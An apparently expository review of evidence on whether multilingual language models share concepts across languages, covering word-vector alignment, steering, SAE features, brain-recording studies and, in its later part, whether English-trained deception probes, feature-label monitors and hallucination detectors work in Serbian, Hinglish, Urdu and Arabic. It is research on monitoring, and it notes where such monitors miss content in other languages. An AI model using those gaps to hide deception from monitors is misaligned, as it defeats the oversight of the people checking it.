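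Greek and American callers mean the same thing by "emergency number" and differ only in which number it is. A shared feature for emergency calls would be appropriate, provided the model combined it with information about the place. Han and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers for universal knowledge and in deeper layers for local knowledge. Steering at both depths improved the balance between the two but did not remove the trade-off. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses SAE features associated with cultures to identify a model's cultural defaults and to change its output. Both results suggest that models can represent local content alongside shared concepts.

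### Shared features with different boundaries

Family terms are a better test, because the languages do group relatives differently. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean, addressed to relatives such as "my father's elder brother". GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, picked the right term from four options 91% of the time, but used an accepted term in 36% of its attempts at writing the messages.

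The multiple-choice result doesn't show that the model makes the fine distinctions, because the wrong options weren't chosen to be close alternatives and a rough idea of the relative might be enough to answer correctly. The errors are more informative. GPT-OSS-120B always produced the right Hindi word for a father's mother, but it also used "dadiji", a word for that grandmother, for a mother's mother. We would expect this error if the model represented both women as "grandmother", as English does, and then chose the more common Hindi word. But a preference for the common word could cause the same error without any English influence. Comparing the middle-layer vectors for the two relatives would help distinguish these explanations.

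Other models have kept each language's conceptual boundaries separate. *Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References* (2018) tested a small model trained to name colours in English and Chinese on 330 colours. In each language, the model mostly grouped the colours as a model trained only on that language did. An exception was "teal", which the English-only model used for a few colours, while neither the bilingual model nor the Chinese-only model had a common word for it. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot gave opposing judgements in English and Japanese about whether someone knows how to do something. Each judgement matched that of the language's speakers, so the paper counts both as correct.

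A model can use the same feature for two languages even when their concepts differ. Suppose a feature's activity rises steadily from 0 for pure green to 10 for pure blue. Speakers of one language start saying "blue" at 5, and speakers of another start using their nearest equivalent at 7. A colour at 6 is blue in the first language and green in the second, but the feature's activity is 6 in both. The feature represents where a colour falls between green and blue, and the model applies a different boundary for each language when it produces a word.

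A feature shared by words for relatives may represent only what their meanings have in common. For example, a feature active on "uncle", "tau" and "chacha" could mean "brother of a parent". Finding it would not show that the model treats the two Hindi words as equivalent, because other features could encode whether the uncle is older or younger than the father. Researchers could remove the shared feature and, separately, the features that distinguish the two Hindi words. If the model has the Hindi concepts, the second removal should make it confuse "tau" with "chacha" without affecting its use of "uncle" in English.

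## Asking whether text statistics alone explain the sharing

A sceptic can accept that a model uses a shared representation for different languages, and that this representation isn't made of English words, but still deny that it consists of concepts. People who speak different languages write about many of the same things, so their words fall into similar patterns. A program that recorded only those patterns could match one language to another without understanding either.

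Suppose we score pairs of English words by how similar their contexts are in a large collection of text. "Dog" and "cat" score 0.8, "cat" and "milk" score 0.4, and "dog" and "milk" score 0.2. In a language we can't read, the words A and B score 0.8, B and C score 0.4, and A and C score 0.2. Using only these scores, someone who had never seen an animal could work out that the best match for A is "dog", for B "cat" and for C "milk".

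Methods that match words across languages without a dictionary rely on this idea. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) quotes a 2016 statement of it by Barone, who reasoned that if people use languages to convey similar information in similar contexts, the languages should be "approximately isomorphic", meaning that the words in each have nearly the same relations to one another. This distributional argument is harder to answer than objections about script or spelling, because changing the alphabet doesn't change how words are used.

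### Translating words with a single matrix

The best-known early demonstration uses a much simpler system than a modern language model. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained small networks to predict words from their neighbours, separately for each language. Each word ended up with one vector, and words with similar neighbours had similar vectors. The researchers then took 5,000 frequent English words and their Spanish translations and looked for the matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

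Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − zᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the vector of an English word and zᵢ is the vector of its Spanish translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and chose the Spanish word whose vector was nearest to the result.

For the next 1,000 English words, the nearest Spanish word was the right translation 33% of the time, and the nearest five included it 51% of the time. Comparing spellings gave 13% and 24%. Czech is less like English, but the results were nearly as good (27% and 47%). With several billion words of news text, the figures for English to Spanish rose to 53% and 75%. The researchers made the test harder by counting synonyms as mistakes and removing names, which would have been easy to match.

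Mikolov and colleagues explain the match by saying that languages share concepts grounded in the real world, for instance that a cat is an animal smaller than a dog. But the system learned only from text. It gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about animals or baseball, and it can't write a sentence or draw a conclusion. If such a system can match two languages, a match is weak evidence that a more capable system has concepts.

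Later researchers found a looser match than these results suggest. Søgaard and colleagues linked each word to its nearest neighbour and compared the resulting graphs across languages. The graphs differed even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, though this test is strict because a single changed neighbour is enough to fail it. They also tested a method by Conneau and colleagues that needs no dictionary. One network learns to map English vectors into the space of another language, while a second is trained to distinguish the mapped vectors from that language's own. The table compares this method with one that starts from words spelled the same in both languages.

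| English to | Correct without any dictionary | Correct starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 83% |
| Polish | 47% | 53% |
| Hungarian | 45% | 47% |
| Turkish | 33% | 39% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28% |
| Estonian | 0% | 31% |

The right-hand column suggests that the near-zero results do not refute Barone's hypothesis, because a few thousand words of overlap, or fewer, would not help if the Finnish and English patterns had nothing in common. The method without a dictionary also did roughly as well on Greek, Finnish and Estonian as on Turkish in about one run in ten. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from the search for the right mapping. The method did much worse when the two collections of text came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. The distributional argument predicts this, because the patterns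 should match only if people are writing about similar things.

Some of the mismatch comes from a shortage of text. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, trained Spanish vectors on about as much text as exists for Quechua and found that Spanish was then as hard to match with English as Quechua is. Controlling for such factors more than halved the gap between Spanish and Basque but didn't close it, so differences between the languages also matter. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) found that the best matrix changes gradually from one region of the vocabulary to another, so a matrix that suits words for vitamins will fit words for distant subjects less well.

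### Models that each learned one language

Language models match each other more closely than these word vectors do, even when each is trained on a different language. Zhou and colleagues showed this by comparing Goldfish models of nine languages. They found at most 0.1% English in the training text of the eight non-English models. CKA scores averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. The match improved steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and it was closer for related languages (0.82 for English and German) than for distant ones (0.64 for Chinese and Arabic). Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

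The researchers fitted a rotation to map one model's vectors onto another's, using about 4,000 translated sentences, and tested it on about 1,000 others. For 89% of the test sentences, the nearest vector in the other model belonged to the correct translation. Without the rotation, the figure was 0.2%, hardly better than guessing.

Comparing this 89% with the 33% that Mikolov and colleagues achieved would be misleading. A sentence offers more clues than a word, including its topic, names and numbers, and the search covered about 1,000 sentences instead of more than 100,000 Spanish words. A sceptic could say the Goldfish models are doing what word vectors do, with longer contexts.

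Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one model can use another's vectors. They gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its vectors at "France". Then they gave the German model a similar prompt about another country, replaced the vectors at that country's name with the rotated English ones, and checked whether "Paris" became more likely. It did in 85% of cases. Vectors from the German model itself worked in 98% of cases, and random vectors worked in about half. English vectors without the rotation did worse than random ones. The rotated vectors worked less often for French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, but in at least 66% of cases.

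The researchers describe the patch as flipping the German model's prediction, which is more than this measure supports. A rise in the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 2% counts as a success, even if the model still answers "Tokyo". They also chose the starting layer for the patches based on how well the patches worked. Still, the result shows that information about France carries over from one model to the other, because a rotation fitted on whole sentences would be unlikely to work on single country names unless the models encode both in related ways.

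*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure. It replaced a single vector in one model with a rotated and rescaled vector that another model had produced for a different fact, and counted a success only when the receiving model generated that fact's answer. Across 20 pairs of models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate was 41%. It was 55% when the replacement came from the receiving model itself, and at most 2.2% with random or shuffled rotations. A chain of two rotations through a third model worked almost as well as a direct rotation. However, the examples are in English, and models such as Llama and Gemma presumably learned from much of the same web text. The experiment is therefore better evidence that different models form similar representations than that different languages share them.

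The Goldfish result shows that joint training isn't necessary for similarity. Zhou and colleagues conclude that alignment can emerge from "the structure of language and the world it describes". A sceptic would accept that the structure of language can produce alignment, but would ask what the structure of the world adds to the explanation.

The Goldfish models share directions only after someone supplies translations and fits a rotation. Similar patterns of words can therefore explain why two languages have the same geometry, but not why "small" and "petit" activate the same feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That requires something in the multilingual model's training to connect the languages.

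### Artificial languages with a common grammar

Doshi and colleagues looked for that connection by generating their own languages, in which they knew every rule. Each sentence grows from a single hidden symbol in four steps:

1. Draw a starting symbol from a set of 16.
2. Replace it with a pair of symbols, using one of four rules for that symbol.
3. Replace each of those symbols in the same way, and repeat until there are 16.
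4. Keep only the last row of 16 symbols as the sentence, and hide the rest.

Two languages use the same rules for the upper rows but different rules, and entirely different symbols, for the lower ones. To make a translation, the researchers generate the upper rows once, then fill in the lower rows separately for each language. We can think of the upper rows as what a sentence is about and the lower rows as its wording, although the symbols don't refer to anything. Languages that share more rows are more closely related.

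The best way to predict the next symbol is to start from the symbols seen so far, infer the hidden symbols directly above them, then the row above those, and so on towards the top, before working back down to the next position in the sentence. The first and last steps use rules for one language, while the middle steps involve hidden symbols common to both. If each layer of a transformer carries out one step, its representations of the two languages should be most similar in the middle layers.

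Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers on these sentences. Similarity increased when the languages had more rules in common, when there was more training text, and when the rarer language made up a larger share of it. Models trained separately on each language also became similar to one another. All of these results resemble what researchers observe in real models, so a model could show the same patterns without having learned about anything outside its text.

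Similar geometry did not bring shared directions, however. If every training sentence was in a single language, a probe for a hidden symbol failed to carry over from one language to the other, even with more training text. It worked only after the researchers introduced code-switching, which means mixing two languages within one text. Each piece of a sentence had a probability ε of appearing in the other language instead. With P training sentences, the number of useful mixtures grows in proportion to εP, so the amount of training text needed for coordinate alignment should follow

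P_threshold ∝ 1/ε

The trained models matched this prediction. If the share of switched pieces falls from 10% to 1%, a model needs about ten times as many sentences.

This completes the distributional argument. Common patterns give languages a similar geometry, and text that mixes languages leads the model to use the same directions for them. Real training text contains many such mixtures, including language lessons, quotations and bilingual websites. Real languages may also need less code-switching than the artificial ones, because they share digits, names and many loanwords, while the artificial languages share no symbols.

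The main limitation is that Doshi and colleagues built in the common upper grammar themselves. Their models show what would happen if English and Polish had a common hidden structure with different wording below it, but not whether the two languages actually have one. One prediction of the theory held in OLMo and Mistral, where removing the information inherited from the previous layer made the languages more similar. This supports the layered picture somewhat, although other theories might predict it too.

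### Why facts sometimes stay in one language

The common world does not seem to be enough to produce common representations. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, found that two models can learn the same facts equally well without both representing them in a language-independent way. They trained transformers with about two million parameters on invented facts, such as where Alice Brown was born, in two artificial languages. Some facts appeared in both languages, and the rest in only one.

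The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which they had learned them, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The difference depended on whether a model represented a fact in the same way in both languages. To measure this, Blum and colleagues used a unification score:

unification = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X is the set of vectors for a fact in one language, Y is the set for the same fact in the other, and "sim" is their average similarity. For example, if different wordings have a similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the ratio is 0.67. Across many training runs, the score correlated with accuracy in the other language at 0.97. Models that transferred facts poorly went through an early phase in which sentences in the same language had similar vectors even if they stated different facts.

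Blum and colleagues identified two causes of this separation. One is that the language of a text can hint at the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model can improve its early guesses about a birthplace just by recognising Spanish. The researchers added the same number of new facts to two copies of a dataset, making each answer equally common in both languages in one copy and worsening the imbalance in the other. Facts transferred better with the balanced copy, even though it had no more facts that appeared in both languages than the other copy did.

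The other cause is that a language can be easy to recognise. When the models processed text letter by letter instead of word by word, they needed more context to identify the language, and facts transferred better. Writing one language in capital letters undid part of the gain. In four open models, the proportion of tokens a language shared with English correlated with how consistently the model answered factual questions in both languages (0.69 on average).

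These results partly support the sceptic, because whether a model represents a fact once or twice can depend on capital letters, which have nothing to do with the fact. But only the models with common representations could use in one language what they had learned in the other. This transfer is harder to dismiss as an accidental resemblance between two sets of word patterns.

The languages in these experiments were only sets of sentence templates, and people, cities and years had the same spelling in both. These shared names could connect the languages, which probably explains why some facts transferred even without translated text, while none did between Doshi and colleagues' languages. When the spellings differ, as with "Londres" and "London", a model must also learn that both names refer to the same city.

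In real models, words from different languages seem to start out separate and merge later. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked this in BLOOM-560M, an open multilingual model with published checkpoints. After 1,000 training steps, a probe could identify a text's language well from any layer. After 400,000 steps, the probe's accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and dipped again in the middle layers, but the last layers still encoded the language clearly.

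The researchers also scored every neuron on how well its activity distinguished sentences containing a particular word sense, such as "earthquake", from other sentences, using 200 senses in each language. Early in training, neurons that scored high for "earthquake" in one language often scored low for it in another, but the scores later became much more similar. The researchers report that activating neurons identified from Spanish text led the model to write coherent English about the concept, which suggests that these neurons had become more closely tied to the concept than to Spanish.

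Sentences about earthquakes also tend to mention damage and rescue, so some of the merged neurons may respond to a subject area rather than the concept. The pattern also seems to conflict with Blum and colleagues' finding that their successful models unified the languages early. Tiny models with identical names in both languages may unify them sooner. Körner and colleagues saw no such separate stage in EuroLLM, perhaps because their first checkpoint came after it.

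Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the merging to compression. A model has limited room, and one representation for "house", "casa" and "Haus" takes up less than three would. If compression were the main cause, smaller models should share more between languages, because they have less room. Anthropic reported the opposite when comparing Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. But larger models usually get more training too, so the comparison doesn't refute the compression hypothesis. A fairer test would be to train models of several sizes on the same text until they predict it equally well, and then compare how much they share.

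### Recovering structure or reproducing text

One explanation for this convergence is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024: capable models are all recovering the structure of the same reality. The other, deflationary explanation is that models become similar because they solve the same prediction task on similar text.

In the artificial languages, the two readings describe the same process, because hidden symbols produced the text and the best possible predictor has to infer them. A model that represents these symbols is predicting well and has recovered something real, at least within that small world. So "it only predicts the next word" is a poor argument that a model has no structured representation of what produced its text.

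For natural language, it is hard to say what produced the text. "Unicorn" and "licorne" appear in similar contexts, so a model can match them as easily as "horse" and "cheval", even though unicorns don't exist. People in many countries also write that red enrages bulls, although bulls are insensitive to red. Models trained on different languages would probably converge on that association too. They most directly recover how people think and write about things, which usually resembles how things are.

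Researchers could distinguish the two readings by looking for cases where what people write differs from what is true. Suppose people writing in French and Chinese both say that red angers bulls, but scattered facts about animal vision in each language imply otherwise. Support would go to the platonic reading if models converged on the truth, and to the deflationary one if they converged on the myth.

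Even if text statistics alone explained the sharing, it wouldn't follow that the models lacked concepts. Most people learn what a unicorn is from stories and pictures, and we still say they have the concept. Word patterns are alike in French and English partly because speakers of both languages have similar concepts to express, so the sceptic's explanation also relies on concepts, though they are the writers' rather than the model's.

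In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression's form and what someone intends to communicate with it, which is something outside language. In their best-known example, an octopus taps a cable between two stranded islanders, studies their messages for a long time, then cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. It manages small talk, but it can't give a useful reply when the islander describes a new invention made of coconuts or asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, because it has never encountered any of these things.

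A current model would give sensible advice about the bear, since people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, so the example now looks wrong as a prediction about what a system trained on enough text can do. But its claim about meaning doesn't depend on such performance, and evidence from several languages barely affects it. A second cable carrying French would let the octopus match "coconut" with "noix de coco", but it still wouldn't have encountered a coconut. Similarly, we could use a dictionary between two languages we don't know to find which words correspond, but not to learn what any of them means.

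Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a representation needs some connection to the world but deny that the connection requires senses or a body. On their account, a model's internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. The information can come through the people who wrote the text, much as we know about distant cities from other people's reports. Fine-tuning on human feedback can select for such states because it rewards true answers, not just probable ones.

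This reply works better for a model like Claude than for the Goldfish models, which converge even though they learned only to predict text. Convergence therefore can't connect a representation to the world, though it could extend an existing connection to other languages. If feedback in English gives a feature the function of tracking Paris, and the same feature is active in French, the French word would presumably be connected to Paris too.

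The dispute also matters less for some standards of having a concept than for others. Under a conceptual-role theory, a model's grasp of smallness depends on whether it draws the right inferences from it, and neither the octopus nor the Goldfish comparison tests that. The antonym experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer to testing it. The distributional argument can explain why the inserted features for heat worked in three languages, but it explains less about how the model learned to form opposites.

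### Brain activity as an outside check

Researchers can check a model's vectors against brain recordings, which are not text. If the vectors reflect what a sentence means to people, they should help predict the brain activity of someone who hears it, perhaps even in another language.

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used brain recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 29 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own language. The recordings were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They also took vectors for the text from three BERT models, each trained on a single language. After a rotation, the vectors for matching sentences correlated only slightly across the three models. The correlation was on average 0.12 higher than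 in untrained models.

For each listener, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts activity in each part of the brain from the vectors in that listener's language. They tested it on a part of the story they hadn't used for fitting. A formula fitted on an English listener also predicted the activity of French and Mandarin listeners at the corresponding sentences, in nearly the same regions and only slightly less well.

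This is good evidence that the listeners' brains responded in similar ways to the same story. It is weaker evidence about models, because the predictions for French listeners came from English vectors. If English vectors predict English listeners' brain responses, and French listeners respond similarly, then English vectors will also predict French listeners' responses, whether or not the French model resembles the English one. In a further test with a multilingual model, the researchers replaced the vectors with those for translations of the story. Predictions were better from languages whose vectors were closer to those of the listener's own language.

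The largest study of this kind covers 21 languages. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025) presented an early version, and *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026) describes the version that *Nature Neuroscience* published in November 2026. The researchers fitted a formula on brain recordings from all but one of the languages, then applied it to a multilingual model's vectors for the remaining language, where its predictions were reliable. This tests the model more directly than the main experiment by Zada and colleagues, because the model must encode the information that predicts brain responses in a compatible way across the old languages and the new one.

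In its abstract, the preprint *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses* says only that what the languages have in common "appears to be related to a shared meaning space". *Open reviews* (2025), a review of an earlier draft by one of Zada's co-authors, found the results compelling overall but questioned several choices, including the use of only two or three participants per language. The researchers excluded people whose brain activity didn't correlate positively with that of others who heard the same recording, and the reviewer thought this might have removed about two-thirds of the original sample. They also located each person's language regions with an English test, which could favour regions that respond alike to all languages, and then averaged activity across those regions and across people into one signal. The published version may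 have addressed some of these concerns.

A single averaged signal can't distinguish one concept from another. It might follow changes of topic, sentence difficulty or the excitement of the story, all of which survive translation. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Finn, 2026) reports that 1–3% of the dimensions of a model's vectors predict brain activity as well as the full vectors do. The features that make "small" and "petit" alike may or may not lie in those dimensions. *The Score Is Not the Structure* warns that a similarity score between a model and a brain can stay high after the real correspondence is gone.

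Successfully predicting brain activity doesn't establish Veerakone's claim that large language models "interpret language much like the human brain". Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that such results can narrow down theories of how the brain works but can't identify the mechanism by themselves. A sceptic can also reply that people wrote the text, so its patterns should help predict brain activity even if the system that extracts them understands nothing.

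More informative comparisons would use sentences that contain the same words but differ in meaning. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes an fMRI study of sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", in which models organised the meanings differently from people. Denning and colleagues likewise found only weak evidence for roles in models' sentence vectors. Running the same test in Serbian, where endings mark who bit whom, would show whether what brains and models share across languages includes these roles or only the concepts of dog, man and biting.

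## Applying an interpretability finding in another language

Researchers derive most features, labels and probes from English text, but people use the same models in many languages. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), for example, studied probes for different types of deception only in English. It leaves open whether the findings hold for languages with a different structure or for cultures with different norms about deception.

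Suppose an engineer has three results from English text: a feature labeled "deception", a probe that distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones, and a direction that makes the model more truthful when added to its activations. Whether each result carries over to Serbian depends on a different condition.

- The label holds if the feature is active on deception in Serbian, and strongly enough to notice.
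- The probe works if English and Serbian have coordinate alignment for honesty, so that the model encodes it along the same direction in both. The scores must also fall in a similar range, or the English threshold will be wrong.
- Steering works if the model's later layers respond to the added direction in the same way when the text is Serbian. The model need not produce that direction by itself while reading Serbian.

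The experiments with artificial languages suggest that mixed-language training text makes coordinate alignment more likely, but the alignment may still not hold for a particular property in a particular language. Success in transferring one kind of result is also weak evidence that others will transfer, since a probe can fail in a language where steering works, and vice versa.

### Labels tested in Serbian

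The most careful test of labels comes from *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, which used the same sentences to test labels and to measure feature overlap in Serbian. Karne tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of automatically labelled features, in four layers of Gemma 3 27B.

For each sentence, Karne kept the features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Another language model then discarded about a third of the labels because they didn't describe content, such as labels for spelling or formatting. A remaining label, such as "diseases and conditions" or "political leaders", implies that the feature should be active on the same content in any language. The miss rate is how often the feature was inactive on another version of the sentence.

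| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate divided by Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53 of the 27B model, the features missed 30.1% of Serbian sentences on average over the two scripts, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. The gap was wider in Gemma 3 1B, where the features at the last layer tested missed 5.9% of English paraphrases and 53.8% of Serbian sentences. Still, the 27B model's features at layer 53 were inactive on about 95% of unrelated sentences, so they did respond to most of the Serbian content.

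Part of the gap between English and Serbian comes from how Karne chose the features. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of English wordings for half of the sentences and on 30% for the other half, so it misses 40% overall. Out of 100 sentences, it will be active on 45 from the easy half and 15 from the hard half. If we test it on one paraphrase of each of these 60, it will miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 25% in total. Keeping only sentences on which the feature was active has lowered its English miss rate from 40% to 25%. If it also misses 40% of Serbian sentences, but these misses are unrelated to the English ones, its Serbian miss rate stays at 40%. The feature will seem less reliable in Serbian even though it is equally reliable in both languages.

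Karne's choice lowers the Russian rate in the same way, because the Russian original is a rewording of the paraphrase used to choose the features. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Repeating the test with features active on a Serbian sentence and a Russian paraphrase would show how much of the English advantage remains.

The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither to choose features. It is the most reliable of these results. The two versions have the same words and meaning, yet at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. With all four layers combined, the miss rate was 14–23% higher for Cyrillic in every topic category.

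The most likely explanation is the amount of training text in each language. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, compared with 6–7% for Russian and under 0.3% for Serbian. Serbian web text is also mostly in Latin script. Miss rates follow the same order, but three languages are too few to establish the cause.

A model may still represent the content when an expected feature is inactive. Karne points out that a more general, related feature may be active instead, such as one for politics when the feature for political leaders is inactive. This may hardly matter to someone studying what the model understands, but an alarm that relies on the inactive feature would still miss the content.

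Some of the misses also come from inaccurate labels rather than a difference between languages. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but only 58% of the missed sentences at least partly contained the labelled concept. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Cyrillic version. If the label were accurate, the feature should have been inactive on all of them. Inaccurate labels presumably cause some of the English misses too, so they make the comparison between languages less clear but still possible.

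A deployed monitor's miss rate could be higher or lower than Karne's figures. Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence, and a monitor that reads every token has more chances to catch the content. But Karne counted any activation above the SAE's threshold, and an engineer might set a higher one to avoid false alarms.

Labels could at least draw on more languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that used text in 15 languages to write and score labels for 540 features, at a cost of about $50. Such labels could show users when a feature's strongest examples are all in English, though they won't make the feature respond to Serbian.

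### A deception probe with perfect scores

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the best result for any probe in a second language. Nyoma tested Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions about capital cities in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The model answered each question honestly when asked directly, but lied when the prompt told it to play a fiction game in which the true answer was wrong.

Nyoma recorded how similar each activation vector was to the vectors for 48 neutral English prompts, and trained a linear probe on these 48 numbers using only English answers. In all four other languages, the probe's AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer) was 1.000. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was still 1.000 when Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts, lengthening them from about 43 tokens to 73 to match the prompts for lies.

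Every language used the same 48 reference prompts, so a language whose vectors were rotated relative to English would have given different similarities. This is good evidence that the five languages have coordinate alignment for something. Whether that something is deception is less clear, because every lie came with a request to play a game and every honest answer with a plain question. A probe that detected the request would also have scored 1.000. Filler doesn't rule this out, since it contains no request.

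Nyoma acknowledges the problem of the shared template and reports a separate experiment that trained the probe on lies elicited one way and tested it on lies elicited another way, through a bluffing game. The AUROC averaged 0.873 within the same family of models, so the probe's success depended only partly on the template. Another useful control would keep the fiction game but ask the model to stay truthful within it. If the probe still flagged the model's answers as lies, it would be detecting the game.

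A common check on a probe is to compare it with a classifier that uses only the words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies this check to truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a probe trained on statements containing "larger than" correctly judged only 7% of statements containing "smaller than". The word classifier got 0% right, so the probe had probably learned something almost as dependent on the wording. But the check is too easy to pass when the test is in another language. English words rarely occur in Chinese sentences, so the word classifier will fail there even if the probe has learned to detect a request for fiction. Comparisons between languages need controls that preserve the meaning of the request.

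Other work suggests that role-play is a real problem for such probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-tested eight published probes on models playing characters who state falsehoods, and reports failures on role-play and reliance on spurious correlations.

How well a probe detects lies may depend as much on the kind of lie as on the language. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of statements, including facts, logical inferences and events in fiction. Probes trained on one type mostly worked on the others, but they did little better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own earlier answer to agree with the user. A probe detected these lies well when its training data included them alongside the other types. A probe could therefore get excellent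 results on factual lies translated into ten languages and still miss sycophantic lies in English.

### Hallucination probes in other languages

The false statements a monitor encounters are more likely to be ordinary mistakes than lies told on request. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true, and probes can often detect hallucinations from the model's activations.

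In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) studied Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type every day. Three open models with 7–8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. Singh created the Hinglish versions artificially, keeping the Hindi grammar and aiming to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. On Hinglish, probes trained on English answers had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.939, and probes trained on Hindi answers had AUROCs of 0.939 to 0.991.

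These scores are probably too optimistic. The Hinglish questions are altered copies of the questions used to train the Hindi probes, so those probes may have partly learned which questions a model gets wrong. Correct answers were also rare. Mistral 7B answered fewer than 1% of the 2,242 Hinglish questions correctly, so a single correct answer can shift the AUROC by several hundredths.

The labels may also be unreliable. Singh counted an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with those of a reference answer, so a correct answer inside a long sentence, or in English where the reference was in Hindi, could count as a hallucination. Mistral answered 61% of the English questions correctly, and a fall to under 1% is suspiciously large, even though it was given the passage. If the labels are wrong, the probe may be detecting long answers or answers in the wrong language. Naturally written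 Hinglish is also less regular than Singh's version, as Singh acknowledges.

A larger study by Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about transfer from English. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for facts such as the capital of Irion County. They then trained a small neural network to recognise wrong answers from the outputs of the last layer's attention block. The table gives average AUROCs for the questions about capitals. The figures for training on English are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage losses the researchers report.

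| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The detectors trained on English had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English but performed close to chance in Urdu. The Urdu activations contained the information, since detectors trained on Urdu could find it. Training on all five languages together recovered nearly all of the lost performance. This might mean that the languages share a direction that can't be identified from English examples alone, but the detector had 256 hidden units and could instead have learned a separate rule for each language.

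Nyoma's probe also dealt with capital cities and was perfect in German, where these detectors scored 0.62. The difference in task probably explains much of this gap, because being told to lie is more distinctive than being mistaken about a county in Texas. The layer may also matter. Datta and colleagues used the last layer, where the model is about to output a token in a particular language. Middle layers usually have more in common across languages, so a detector trained there might transfer better.

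Transfer also varies between models, so a method that works across languages in one model may fail in another. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) translated 772 questions about common misconceptions into Arabic and tested six models. In Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English answers did as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic (both scored 0.78). In SILMA 9B, a model adapted for Arabic, the detector trained on Arabic scored 0.79, but the one trained on English scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

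Their detector used measures of how activations and attention change between layers, and the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. These probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled the measurements separately in each language. This requires a sample of Arabic answers, but there is no need to know which are correct. Rescaling corrects a difference in range, but it can't help when the pattern that distinguishes right from wrong answers is different, as it may be in SILMA.

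Results for grammar probes are similarly mixed. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested five models in six languages. In every model, fewer probes succeeded on another language than on the one they were trained on, though a fair number still did.

### Steering agreement in seventeen languages

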